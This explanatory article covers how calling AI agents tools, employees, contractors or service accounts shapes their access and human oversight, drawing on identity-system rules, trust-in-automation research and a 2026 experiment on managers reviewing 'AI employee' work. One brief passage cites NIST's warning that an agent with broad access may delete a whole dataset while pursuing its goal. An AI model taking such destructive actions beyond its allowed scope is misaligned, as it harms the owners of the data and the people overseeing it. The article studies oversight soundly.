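# How the mental categories people apply to AI agents shape the controls they get

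## What categories are AI agents put in, and what controls come with each?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending email or changing files, rather than only return text. A program that drafts a reply to a supplier, sends it and updates the supplier's record is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not. Microsoft, which sells software for managing companies' accounts and permissions, describes an agent as an application that pursues a goal by taking in its surroundings, making decisions and acting on them with tools such as web search, databases or other programs.

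Organisations have not settled on what kind of thing an AI agent is. Managers may speak of an agent as a tool, an employee or a teammate, while the IT department records the same agent as a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,102 people across 116 countries, 76% of whom saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. Security staff often use other categories. When the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked organisations what counts as an AI identity, most chose service accounts, chatbots, and the keys and tokens that let one program call another.

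An agent's category is the kind of thing people take it to be, and its label is the word or description that conveys that category. A firm can introduce an agent to its staff as a teammate and still register it as a service account, so it matters whether someone is measuring the category or the label.

### Access and oversight

The controls on an agent consist of access, which is the data it can read and the actions it can take, and oversight, which is what people do to check, approve, correct or stop its work. A firm can be strict about one and lax about the other, though people tend to discuss them as one thing because both limit the damage an agent can do. For example, an agent that can only write drafts may produce drafts that nobody reads, while an agent that can pay any supplier may need a person to sign off on every payment.

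*Back to the Future*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, treats broad access and heavy reliance on human approval as separate problems. An agent with broad access and loose instructions may try unexpected routes to its goal and delete a whole dataset in the process. When an agent relies heavily on human approval, people get worn out and start clicking "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. Narrowing an agent's access can make the approval problem worse, because the agent may have to ask for more permissions more often.

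*Minimal Oversight* (2026) uses α(x,t), a number between 0 and 1, for the share of a class of tasks x that an AI system may handle during a period t. Evidence about the system sets a ceiling on α. How reviewers should divide their time below that ceiling is a separate question, because a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

There is also experimental evidence for treating findings about oversight and findings about access separately. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers identical documents and varied only the description of who or what had drafted them. Among managers whose firms already list agents on organisation charts, the description changed how well they checked the documents. It had little effect on how much decision authority managers thought an AI system should have.

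### Four categories and their defaults

Each category suggests whose account an agent should use, how much access it should have, who should review its work, who should answer for its errors and how its access should end. Firms borrow these answers from the way they already handle spreadsheets, staff, outside suppliers and background programs, but the answers fit agents only loosely. Identity systems, for example, were designed around people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out.

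An agent treated as a tool works under the account of the person using it. One way to arrange this is delegated access, in which the agent acts on behalf of a particular person and within that person's own permissions. Microsoft assigns delegated access to "assistive agents", which carry out tasks on demand for a signed-in user. A finance director's agent can therefore open far more than a clerk's, even when both do the same job. The user checks the output and answers for it, and access ends when the user withdraws it or loses their own. In a cruder arrangement, which NIST warns against, people give the agent their password or run it under their own login. It may then be impossible to prove whether the person or the agent did something.

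An agent treated as an employee or teammate has its own role. Wiles and colleagues define an "AI employee" as an agent that an organisation has given a standard, formal role, for example by assigning it data access, tasks or some authority to act. They add that the technology is often the same as in an agent that a person operates. By convention, the agent gets its own account, with the access that the job requires. A manager supervises the work without redoing it, and access ends when someone closes the role, as it would for a departing employee. It is less clear who is responsible for errors. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2026) that an AI cannot be hired or fired and that some human has to be responsible for the process.

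Contractors get access for one engagement, usually with a narrow scope and an end date. The client checks the delivered work against the agreement, and the contract specifies who pays for mistakes. This category is the least developed for AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, comes closest to describing it with a thought experiment in which one AI agent allows another only to research car prices for an airport trip, or only to book the cheapest car. The permissions can expire after any period, and they widen as confidence grows. Among human workers, contractors differ from employees mostly in scope and duration, and Cybersecurity Magazine's *The Governance Gap Emerging in the Age of AI* puts employees, contractors and partners in one class of human identities.

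An engineer sets up a service account, grants it permissions and leaves the program to run. Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, applies in principle. In practice, according to Built In's *Securing the Future of IAM*, a trade-press opinion piece, companies put human access through approvals and periodic reviews but leave service accounts with broad, permanent access that nobody audits. That habit is older than AI agents. People look at the logs when something breaks, the team that runs the system is responsible for it, and access lasts until somebody removes it.

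Many organisations use several of these arrangements at once. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, 52% named an application or workload identity (an account for a piece of running software), 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Of the respondents, 63% agreed that different teams describe agents inconsistently. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so there is reason to be cautious about its more alarming findings, though less so about the counts of account types.

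The same survey also casts doubt on how firmly the conventions hold. Under the tool convention, the user is responsible for errors. Although 31% of respondents had agents running under human identities, only 6% said that the person who started an agent is responsible for its unintended actions. The most common answer was security or IT teams, at 28%, and 15% did not know.

### One invoice agent in four categories

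Wiles and colleagues describe an imaginary AI agent called Heath Ledger that reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares payments. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager must sign off before any money goes out. The table places the same software in each category and shows the conventions in simplified form. It is not evidence of what firms do.

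| | Tool | Employee or teammate | Contractor | Service account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The clerk's own | Its own, in the finance team | A temporary one | One that belongs to the payment program, perhaps shared |
| Access | Everything the clerk can open | What a payables job needs | One agreed batch of invoices and orders | Whatever the engineer granted at setup |
| Review | The clerk checks each match | A manager approves payment runs | The client checks the finished batch | Engineers look when an error appears |
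| Who answers | The clerk | The manager, though colleagues may blame the agent | The supplier, as far as the contract provides | The team that runs the system |
| End of access | The clerk withdraws it or leaves | Someone closes the role | The end date arrives | Someone remembers to delete the account |

Microsoft's invoice agent for its Business Central accounting software combines controls from several categories. *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent with its own user identity that creates only drafts, each of which a person must approve before it enters the accounts. According to *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*, the agent's account resembles those of other users, but its default permissions cover only what invoice processing needs, and administrators choose who may supervise it. The agent therefore has roughly an employee's account, a contractor's scope and a tool's level of checking.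 The designers could choose each setting separately, and so could any firm, so if a category's default controls do appear together in practice, there must be some reason for it.

### Three routes from category to control

One way categories may shape controls is through what people expect the agent to be able to do. People approach a new system with a mental model, a working idea of what it is and how it will behave, and a category gives them one ready-made. Ransbotham and colleagues summarise the usual categories as tools, which behave predictably once in place, and workers, who adapt but need managing because they may pursue goals of their own. It is hard to predict whether a category will loosen or tighten controls. People who think of an agent as an "employee" might assume it is competent and give it wide access with light checking, or they might equally see it as a new hire who needs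 watching.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 17 users of an agent embedded in workplace teams, makes both readings plausible. The expectations attached to "tool" and "teammate" were neither stable nor widely shared, and one team that thought of the agent as a new hire kept it to low-stakes tasks. If a word raises opposite expectations in different people, its average effect could be close to zero even where individuals react strongly.

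The category people put an agent in also affects how closely they check it, because it changes whom they expect to be blamed for errors. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles gave the example of a person who finds an error in a spreadsheet and thinks "I made a mistake". A person who has started calling the spreadsheet Steve may think that Steve made it. Earlier research on accountability found that people scrutinise their material harder when they expect others to judge their decisions. So a label that shifts the expected blame onto the agent gives a manager less reason to check, even if the manager's opinion of the agent's ability has not changed. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, because people assign responsibility to a system that cannot bear consequences. The argument is mainly about oversight, but it could extend to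 access, since a manager who expects the blame has a motive to keep permissions narrow. That extension is conjecture.

When someone picks a form, an account type or a policy for an agent, the rules attached to that choice take effect regardless of what anyone believes about the agent. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, an agent acting for a user works within the rights that the user delegates, while an agent with its own identity uses rights that administrators grant to it directly. Microsoft advises against using either of the older account types, ordinary service principals and ordinary user accounts, for agents. Service principals, which are Entra's records for applications, do not require a sponsor, the named person who answers for an agent's account. User accounts are subject to security policies written for human sign-ins, which do not apply correctly to agents, and routine clean-up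 can cut off an agent's access by mistake.

An agent's account type affects oversight as well as access. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs list actions by an agent identity under service principals and actions by an agent's user account under users. An investigator who searches only one of those groups will miss agent actions recorded in the other.

An outsider may not be able to infer from what a firm's staff call an agent which type of account its administrators chose for it. Qadri and colleagues studied an agent whose developers gave it a friendly persona so that people would treat it as a teammate. The agent ran on a dedicated service account, to which teams could give the same access as a human colleague.

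### Predicting and causing

A category predicts controls if knowing the category helps someone guess the controls. It causes them if changing the category, while the agent and its task stay the same, would change the controls. Suppose a survey found that firms with "AI employees" give their agents wider access than firms with "AI tools". The label might not be the cause, because firms with more capable agents may trust them with more access and also find "employee" a natural name for them.

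Wiles and colleagues raise this problem about their own subject, since organisations choose both which systems they deploy and how they describe them. In their survey, agents on organisation charts were most common in large firms and in technology and financial services, and managers at firms with such agents were more enthusiastic about AI. Any of these differences could explain a gap in access or checking.

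An agent's access may also affect what people call it. For example, staff may start calling an agent a colleague once their firm has connected it to enough systems to do a whole job. Part of the link between the label and access may also come from Wiles and colleagues' definition of an "AI employee", which includes data access and authority to act. A survey that sorted agents by that definition would tend to find that AI employees have more access, even if the label itself had no effect.

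Randomly assigning labels removes most of this problem, because the work is identical and chance decides who sees which description. This method suits the expectation and responsibility routes but not the procedure route, since managers who review documents in an experiment do not open accounts or set permissions. The evidence on procedure comes instead from the rules of identity systems, which show what follows from each account type but not why an administrator chose it. The reason may be convenience. In Baron's survey, 27% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes four or more days of engineering work, and Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may serve as shortcuts. Where that happens, the account type determines the agent's access, even if nobody considered whether the agent is a tool or a colleague.

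Whether a category causes weaker controls or is only correlated with them matters more for some uses than others. An auditor with hundreds of agents to inspect can start with those on shared service accounts if those agents tend to have excess access, whatever the reason. But a company that drops the word "employee" to get more careful checking needs the word itself to be making people less careful.

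## How do labels change what people expect of a machine and how far they trust it?

If a word such as "employee" makes people less careful, it may do so by changing how far they trust the machine. Psychologists studied trust in machines long before AI agents existed. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways in which people use automation badly. They defined misuse as relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or let it bias their decisions. They defined disuse as neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the change affects human performance, and they argued that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

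In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) used trust to explain why people misuse and disuse automation. Their examples are the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

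Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See framed it in terms of trust as an attitude, rather than reliance. In their terms, people over-trust a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrust it when their trust falls short of that.

### Over-trust and under-trust in numbers

Suppose an agent matches 1,000 invoices to purchase orders. A clerk can check a match for $2 and will catch any error, and each missed error costs the firm $30. Checking every match costs $2,000, which is worth paying if more than about 67 matches are wrong, meaning the agent is less than about 93% reliable.

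| | True reliability | What the clerk believes | What the clerk does | Cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 90% | 99% | Checks nothing | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Under-trust | 98% | 80% | Checks everything | $2,000 | $600 |

A mistaken belief about an agent's reliability does harm here only if it falls on the wrong side of 93%. A clerk who thinks the 90% agent is only 80% reliable will check everything, which is the right decision. So a label could lower someone's trust by ten points without affecting their checking, or raise it by two points, past 93%, and stop them checking altogether.

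Rejecting a machine's help can also be sensible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a threshold of roughly 70% to 75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an automated aid than without one.

Lee and See argued that trust should be calibrated on average and should also differ between better and worse systems, which they called resolution, and between the functions of a single system, which they called specificity. Labels provide little specificity because they apply to the whole agent. An agent called an "employee" may be excellent at routine invoices and bad at those in foreign currencies.

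### Trust by category

Lee and See described three ways people come to trust a system. They analyze evidence about it, respond to it emotionally, and judge it by the category they think it belongs to, which takes less effort than analysis. Judging by category is how people trust engineers they have never met, because they rely on the education and regulation behind the role. Lee and See warned that this kind of trust "can be fragile", particularly when something abnormal happens. They also thought a computer's manners could lead people to put it in the wrong category and form distorted expectations of what it can do. Giving an AI agent a job title might have the same effect, because the title carries a role's reputation without the training and rules that earned it.

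Some older experiments suggest that words can affect trust before people have used a machine, or even despite their experience with it. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what an automated system was for, the operators started out with high trust in its purpose. People usually respond more slowly to warnings that are sometimes false, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip understating how often the alarms were false counteracted this delay.

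### When people and machines make the same mistakes

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) argued in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* that people tend to apply the norms of dealing with other people to "intelligent machines", but still react somewhat differently to an automated aid than to a human teammate. One explanation is that people expect machines, but not each other, to be nearly perfect. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes how a machine's error therefore surprises people more and reduces their trust more sharply than the same error by a person. If that is right, people might forgive an "AI employee" for errors that they would hold against an "AI tool".

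More recent experiments cast doubt on this. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments in which a total of 823 participants made decisions about loans, X-rays or a simulated chemical plant. They got recommendations from a source described as an AI system, a decision support system or a human expert, and half of them saw it make an obvious error. In all three settings, participants trusted the human most. For loans, average trust was 84.7 in the human and 76.4 in the AI, compared with 82.6 and 65.7 for X-rays and 78.8 and 66.8 for the chemical plant. Errors tended to reduce trust, but by no more for the machines than for the human. Under-trust was also common. In the X-ray experiment, participants estimated the reliability of their support at 77% on average, when it was 90% or 100%.

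The result may depend on which human people compare the machine with. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues told participants that their support in an X-ray task came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most and the novice least, with the AI in between, and were equally forgiving of all three after errors. Calling an agent an "employee" may therefore affect trust differently depending on whether people picture an expert or a new hire. The effect may also be weaker than in these experiments, because some participants were told that their adviser was a person, while a firm that calls its agent an employee does not usually pretend that it is human.

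### The conceptual metaphor experiments

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to what firms do with labels. They told people that a travel chatbot was modelled on a certain kind of person and tested how this changed their opinion of it. To choose the descriptions, which they called conceptual metaphors, they had crowdworkers rate how competent and how warm a chatbot would be under each one. The first experiment used four:

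- "trained professional travel assistant", which people rated as competent and warm
- "shrewd travel executive", competent but not warm
- "toddler", warm but not competent
- "inexperienced teenager", neither.

A control group got no metaphor.

The researchers hired five customer-support freelancers to type the chatbot's replies, a method known as Wizard of Oz, and trained them to answer in a neutral tone from a fixed database of hotels and flights. The freelancers did not know which metaphor a participant had seen, and the researchers assigned them to conditions at random, so differences between the freelancers should not have favoured any metaphor. Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and had to choose a hotel and two flights. After the researchers excluded 13 people who suspected the chatbot was human, 140 remained.

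| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Metaphors that raised expectations led to worse ratings after use, although the service was the same. Khadpe and colleagues explained this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Participants who saw no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, close to what the high-competence groups expected, so the metaphors lowered expectations more than they raised them. A warm metaphor, however, made people more willing to cooperate with the chatbot, and they wrote more to it, about 101 words per conversation compared with 82.

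A second experiment, with 120 people, compared five warm metaphors ranging from "toddler" to "trained professional". Intention to keep using the chatbot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The last three did not differ significantly, though each group had only about 20 people. Firms are unlikely to call an invoice agent a toddler, and the effect could be small among the labels they might plausibly use.

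Low-competence metaphors also had a drawback, because they made people less willing to try the chatbot. In a third experiment, 80 new participants read a description of the chatbot without using it and rated how likely they were to try it. The average rating was 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.50 for the low-competence ones. The difference between judgements before and after use could matter for controls, because organisations often set an agent's access before they have much experience of it and check its work afterwards. A label that suggests competence might then help an agent get wide access and later make people more critical of its output. This is a guess, since the participants were choosing holidays and did not decide what the chatbot could access.

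The chatbot also performed at a human level throughout, so it could easily exceed the expectations that "toddler" created. Khadpe and colleagues called for further research on agents that are less competent or fail at the task. Participants talked to the chatbot for only 15 to 20 minutes. A capable chatbot was also probably more surprising in 2020, when fewer people had used one, than it would be now.

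### Later work on names and human-like design

Some later research fits the idea that high expectations lead to disappointment. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human-AI teams, that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people overestimate its abilities at first.

Other findings are harder to explain by contrast alone. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) compared the terms "AI" and "algorithmic" in three studies. Users responded more favourably to a system's error when the researchers had called the system AI. Contrast theory might predict the opposite, because people associate "AI" with a more complex system that learns for itself. Their explanation is that people regard an algorithm's errors as permanent, because it follows fixed rules, but think an AI system may do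 better next time. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, participants also forgave the human expert's errors as readily as a novice's, despite their high expectations of the expert.

People may care whether an error will happen again, as well as whether they expected it. Employees usually learn from correction. If the label "employee" leads people to assume that an AI agent also learns from correction when it doesn't, they may stop looking for an error that it will keep making.

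Reviews of human-like design do not settle whether it increases trust. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies from 2023 to mid-2025 and found mixed effects. The evidence looks more consistent in health care, where all four articles on human-like design in a rapid review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), associated it with greater patient trust. In one of them, human-likeness affected people's intention to use a health service only through trust. Four articles are a small sample, though, and patients may want a kind of social presence from a medical chatbot that an accounts team does not want from invoice software.

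### "Dr. AI" as an agent or an instrument

Labels may also influence whom people hold responsible. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to the same controller presented as another human operator. Lee and See report that people's willingness to delegate to the supposed human depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but their willingness to delegate to the machine did not. This may be because operators feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human partner.

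Ratings from the 2022 loan experiment support the same conclusion. Participants rated the human expert as more responsible (5.1 on average) than the AI (3.7) or the decision support system (3.4). The ratings for the two machines did not differ significantly, so the term "AI" on its own did not make the software seem more responsible.

Linguists and psychologists at the University of South Carolina tested a subtler change of wording in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). They recruited 157 students, excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the main details, and analysed the answers of the other 122. Each student read a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice were hospitalised and one died. Fifty-seven students read a version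 that presented the model as an agent, which "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". The other 65 read that a company had designed the model to give advice and that the model had generated the recommendation. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

On average, the wording made almost no difference to how much the students blamed the AI, with mean scores of 49.9 for the agent version and 49.1 for the instrument version. However, the effect of wording varied with experience (interaction p = 0.032). Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the story presented it as an agent, while more experienced students did not. Experience also mattered more than wording overall, with average scores of 59.6 from the least experienced quarter of students and 33.8 from the most experienced quarter.

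Using a statistical model that accounts for experience, the researchers also concluded that the agent wording reduced blame on the company (p = 0.036). But the company's simple average was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3), which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that such wording reduces blame on companies. The two stories also differed in more than grammar, because only the agent version explicitly called the recommendation an error.

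The students were mostly newcomers to AI, with a median experience of 10 out of 100. The paper cites a similar pattern with robots: Kopp and colleagues found that factory workers saw a robot as more human when its description was human-like, but later could not reproduce the effect with technology students. If experience does protect people from the effect of labels, a label such as "employee" should affect how occasional users assign blame more than how staff who work with agents every day do. Both groups differ somewhat from the students, who were judging a company from outside and would not have to answer for the error.

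### What researchers call a teammate

The many experiments on human-AI teams may not all show what happens when people treat an AI system as a teammate, because they study different kinds of team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers containing 54 studies. They identified five distinct types of team, based on features such as how members depended on each other, who led, how they communicated and how long the team lasted. In one study they cite, a person and a facial recognition system decided whom to let into a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI carried out aerial reconnaissance. Their search also found four other experimental papers whose experiments involved no AI.

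Qadri and colleagues report that nearly half of the literature studies what Hughes and Habli call an assistant. One person works with one AI system, the two take turns, and the person is in charge and starts every exchange. In most offices, people would call this using a tool.

As a result, someone who cites these experiments to show how people treat an AI teammate may largely be describing how they treat an assistant, and an average across all the studies would mix arrangements that have little in common. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer from one paper to another. The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of the word "teammate" unless they compare the same arrangement under different names, as Khadpe and colleagues did with their chatbot. Qadri and colleagues add that many of the teams were strangers brought together for a study, with no shared work to return to.

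### Ratings and behaviour

Most of this research measures what people say about a machine. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking participants, and two relied only on behaviour. These answers can be misleading. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that in one experiment, people rated their experience with an AI search tool above ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate.

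Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. By their classification, only six of 18 studies on AI answers and advice examined checking and only two examined scepticism, while nearly all measured reliance. Reliance is a poor measure of the other two, because someone may accept an answer after checking it carefully or without checking it at all.

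A label can also change trust ratings without detectably changing behaviour in the same experiment. In the 2022 loan experiment, participants said they trusted the human expert about eight points more than the AI, but the type of adviser had no detectable effect on how far their decisions departed from its recommendations.

The organisation chart experiment by Wiles and colleagues measured how people checked the AI's work, but the metaphor and "Dr. AI" experiments did not. Their participants rated a chatbot or assigned blame for an accident, and did not have to decide which files an agent could open or find mistakes in its work. A manager who reports more trust in an "AI employee" than in an "AI tool" might still give both the same permissions and catch the same number of errors.

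## Do people check an agent's work less when it is called an employee?

Managers reviewed the work of an "AI employee" about as well, on average, as that of an "AI tool" in the organisation chart experiment by Wiles and colleagues. The researchers gave 813 managers identical flawed documents, telling some that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee had, and the rest that a human employee had. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the AI tool group averaged 0.48. The AI employee group averaged 0.003 lower, with a standard error of 0.019, so an average drop of more than about 0.04 is unlikely.

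The label did seem to matter to managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. When the AI was described as an employee, these managers caught fewer errors, asked for a second reviewer more often and held the AI more responsible. This result is less certain than the average result, because the group was small and managers were not randomly assigned to it.

### The managers and their firms

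The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, most of them in the United States. All worked in the private sector and reviewed documents such as budgets or job descriptions at least quarterly. Of those surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers did not check the charts.

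Firms that list agents on their charts don't always present AI as a teammate. Among managers at these firms, 51% said that the firm presents AI as a teammate and 76% said that it presents AI as a tool. Respondents could choose both. At firms without agents on charts, the figures were 24% and 56%.

Managers at firms that list agents on their org charts were somewhat more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, compared with 59% elsewhere). The experiment did not support this. Even when the description mentioned only an AI tool, their average accuracy score was 0.44, compared with 0.49 for other managers.

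About a week after the survey, the researchers invited everyone to the experiment. Of the 857 people who took part, 44 failed an attention check, leaving 813. The study's entry in a public registry of experiments, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to January 9 to 16, 2026. A March 2026 draft of the paper gives January 2025, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the registry entry also records that Boston University's ethics board cleared the study in December 2025.

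### The task

HR managers were given five job descriptions to review, and finance managers were given five budget documents. The researchers had planted errors in all of them. The managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could, and could highlight, flag and comment on the text.

The accuracy measure, called F1, combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is

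F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are real errors, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.35 and F1 is about 0.47. A manager who flags everything gets high recall but a low F1, because most of the flags are wrong.

After the review, managers could escalate the documents by asking for someone else to look at them. They also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and anyone else. Finally, they answered questions about how much authority AI should have and how they felt about working with it.

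### Results at firms with agents on the chart

The table shows how describing the agent as an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" changed the main results. All figures are in points out of 100, with the AI tool group's average in brackets.

| | All managers | No agents on chart | Agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Asked for a second review at a cost | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
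| Accountability given to themselves | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Wiles and colleagues describe the 6.9-point fall in F1, from 44, as a 16% reduction in error catching. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell from 37% to about 30%, so these managers caught roughly 19% fewer errors. Later versions of the paper changed the estimate very little. HCAMag gives about 16% for the July 2026 version, and Ragnar Heil, who blogs about AI agents, gives 17% for the version available by November.

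The managers were also wrong more often when they flagged something. Precision fell from about 70% to 62%, although the gap between the two kinds of firm was not statistically significant for this measure. Together, the averages imply that managers made only about 9% fewer flags. They seem to have kept checking but with less attention, though the paper does not report how long they spent on each document.

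A human label had no such effect. At firms with agents on their organization charts, managers who thought a human employee called Alex had written the documents scored about five points higher than the AI tool group and were about 14 points less likely to ask for a second review. So managers at these firms did not check less carefully whenever they reviewed a subordinate's work.

In the "Dr. A.I." study, the wording shifted blame only among students with little experience of AI. Among the managers, the shift was largest at firms that had gone furthest in giving AI a formal role. Managers who used AI every day, wherever they worked, responded to the label much like other managers. So familiarity with AI may not protect people from labels, and giving AI a formal role might make a label more believable.

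### Passing the work to someone else

Almost everyone asked for a second review when it was free. To find out who really wanted one, the study attached stakes to asking. Managers who asked won three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Those who did not ask kept what they had. Asking made sense for managers who thought they had probably missed more than half.

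At firms with agents on their charts, half of the managers in the AI tool group asked for a review under these rules, compared with about 72% in the AI employee group. The employee label also raised the share of managers at these firms whose choice to ask or not suited their actual performance, by about 17 points.

That improvement counts in favour of the AI employee group, but it does not show that they knew their own limits better. These managers caught only about 30% of the errors on average, so asking was probably the right choice for most of them, and a group like this will make more correct choices just by asking more often. The managers' decisions to ask did not match their own assessment of their work any more closely.

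Whether more or fewer errors would reach the final documents depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. As an illustration, suppose that managers ask for help regardless of how well they have done and that the second reviewer catches a share q of the errors that remain:

- with the AI tool label, the two reviewers catch 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × q
- with the AI employee label, they catch 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × q.

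The totals are equal when q is about 0.37, the first reviewers' catch rate in the AI tool group. A second reviewer who does better than that would more than make up for the first reviewer's lapse, although the firm would pay for many more reviews. But the second reviewer may see the same label. If the second reviewer catches 37% of what is left under the tool label and only 30% under the employee label, the totals are about 49% and 45%.

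Asking for help may also protect the manager more than it protects the documents. In the latest version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect and say that a second review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". Wiles told HCAMag that managers were not necessarily impressed by the AI, and thought of the work as "already not my job".

This explanation fits the results better than simple over-trust does. If managers had overestimated the AI employee, they should have felt less need for a second opinion and more confidence in signing off. Instead, they asked for more reviews, and the label did not significantly change their confidence. Some over-trust may still be involved, since Wiles also suggested that managers assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee.

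### How much authority managers would give the AI

The AI employee label had no clear effect on how much autonomy managers recommended, which was the experiment's closest measure of access. The researchers asked managers to recommend rules for using an assistant like the one they had worked with, ranging from full autonomy to not using it at all. In the AI tool group, about 42% favoured letting it make at least some decisions without human intervention. The AI employee label raised this by 5.6 points (standard error 4.0), which is not statistically significant. The human label raised it by 23 points, so the question could detect a large difference.

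The evidence is weaker for firms that list agents on their org charts. The label's estimated effect was almost the same at these firms as at others, but the standard error of the difference is about ten points. The experiment might therefore have failed to detect that the label changed support for AI authority by 15 points more, in either direction, at these firms than at others.

Authority to decide is also not quite the same as access. A manager may not want an agent to have the final say over a budget but still let it read every file in the finance department.

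Across the whole sample, the label made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. About 58% of the AI tool group said they would be comfortable doing so, and the share was 11 points higher among those who had just read about an AI employee. The label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or to invest in it rather than hire more people. About 88% of the AI tool group already preferred investing in AI to hiring.

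### How reliable is the subgroup result?

Managers were randomly assigned a description to read, so the label's effect can still be compared fairly among those whose firms had agents on their charts. However, the experiment cannot show that the chart made these managers respond differently from the others, because working at such a firm was not randomly assigned. These managers also worked at larger firms and were less senior. In this group, 43% were at the lowest of the sample's three management levels, compared with 30% of managers elsewhere.

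The group was also small. If its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 60 for each description. The accuracy results cover even fewer, because only 713 managers in the whole sample submitted their reviewed documents.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of firm is strongest for escalation. If the label had the same effect at both, a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. For accuracy, the figure is about 3%, and the gaps in accountability are significant only at the 10% level. Researchers who test several outcomes should expect an occasional result at the 3% level by chance, so the fall in accuracy needs replication more than the rise in escalation does.

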